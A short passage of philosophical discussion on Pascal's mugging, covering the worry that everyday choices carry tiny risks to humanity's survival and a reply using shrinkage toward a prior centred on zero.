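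The mugger then warns Pascal that every ordinary action has some minute chance of affecting humanity's survival. The refusal policy doesn't help here because nobody is asking for money, so there is nobody to deter. Driving to one shop might lead to a collision with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop's bright orange packaging might make a politician more aggressive, so the risks cancel. The mugger answers that the risks are unlikely to be exactly equal, and with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a difference in risk of 10⁻¹⁶ between the two shops is worth one life.

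Hiller and Hasan say their cancelling argument answers Balfour only if the risks are symmetrical, which they believe is true of at least some of them. Shrinkage doesn't require exact symmetry. Pascal can start with a prior centred on zero for the difference between the shops, and a story he invented in a few seconds is almost no evidence about that difference, so the corrected value stays close to zero. He can then choose the shop with the better groceries. The same method would let him fund a vaccine laboratory with published trial results, because those results are evidence about what his money would do.
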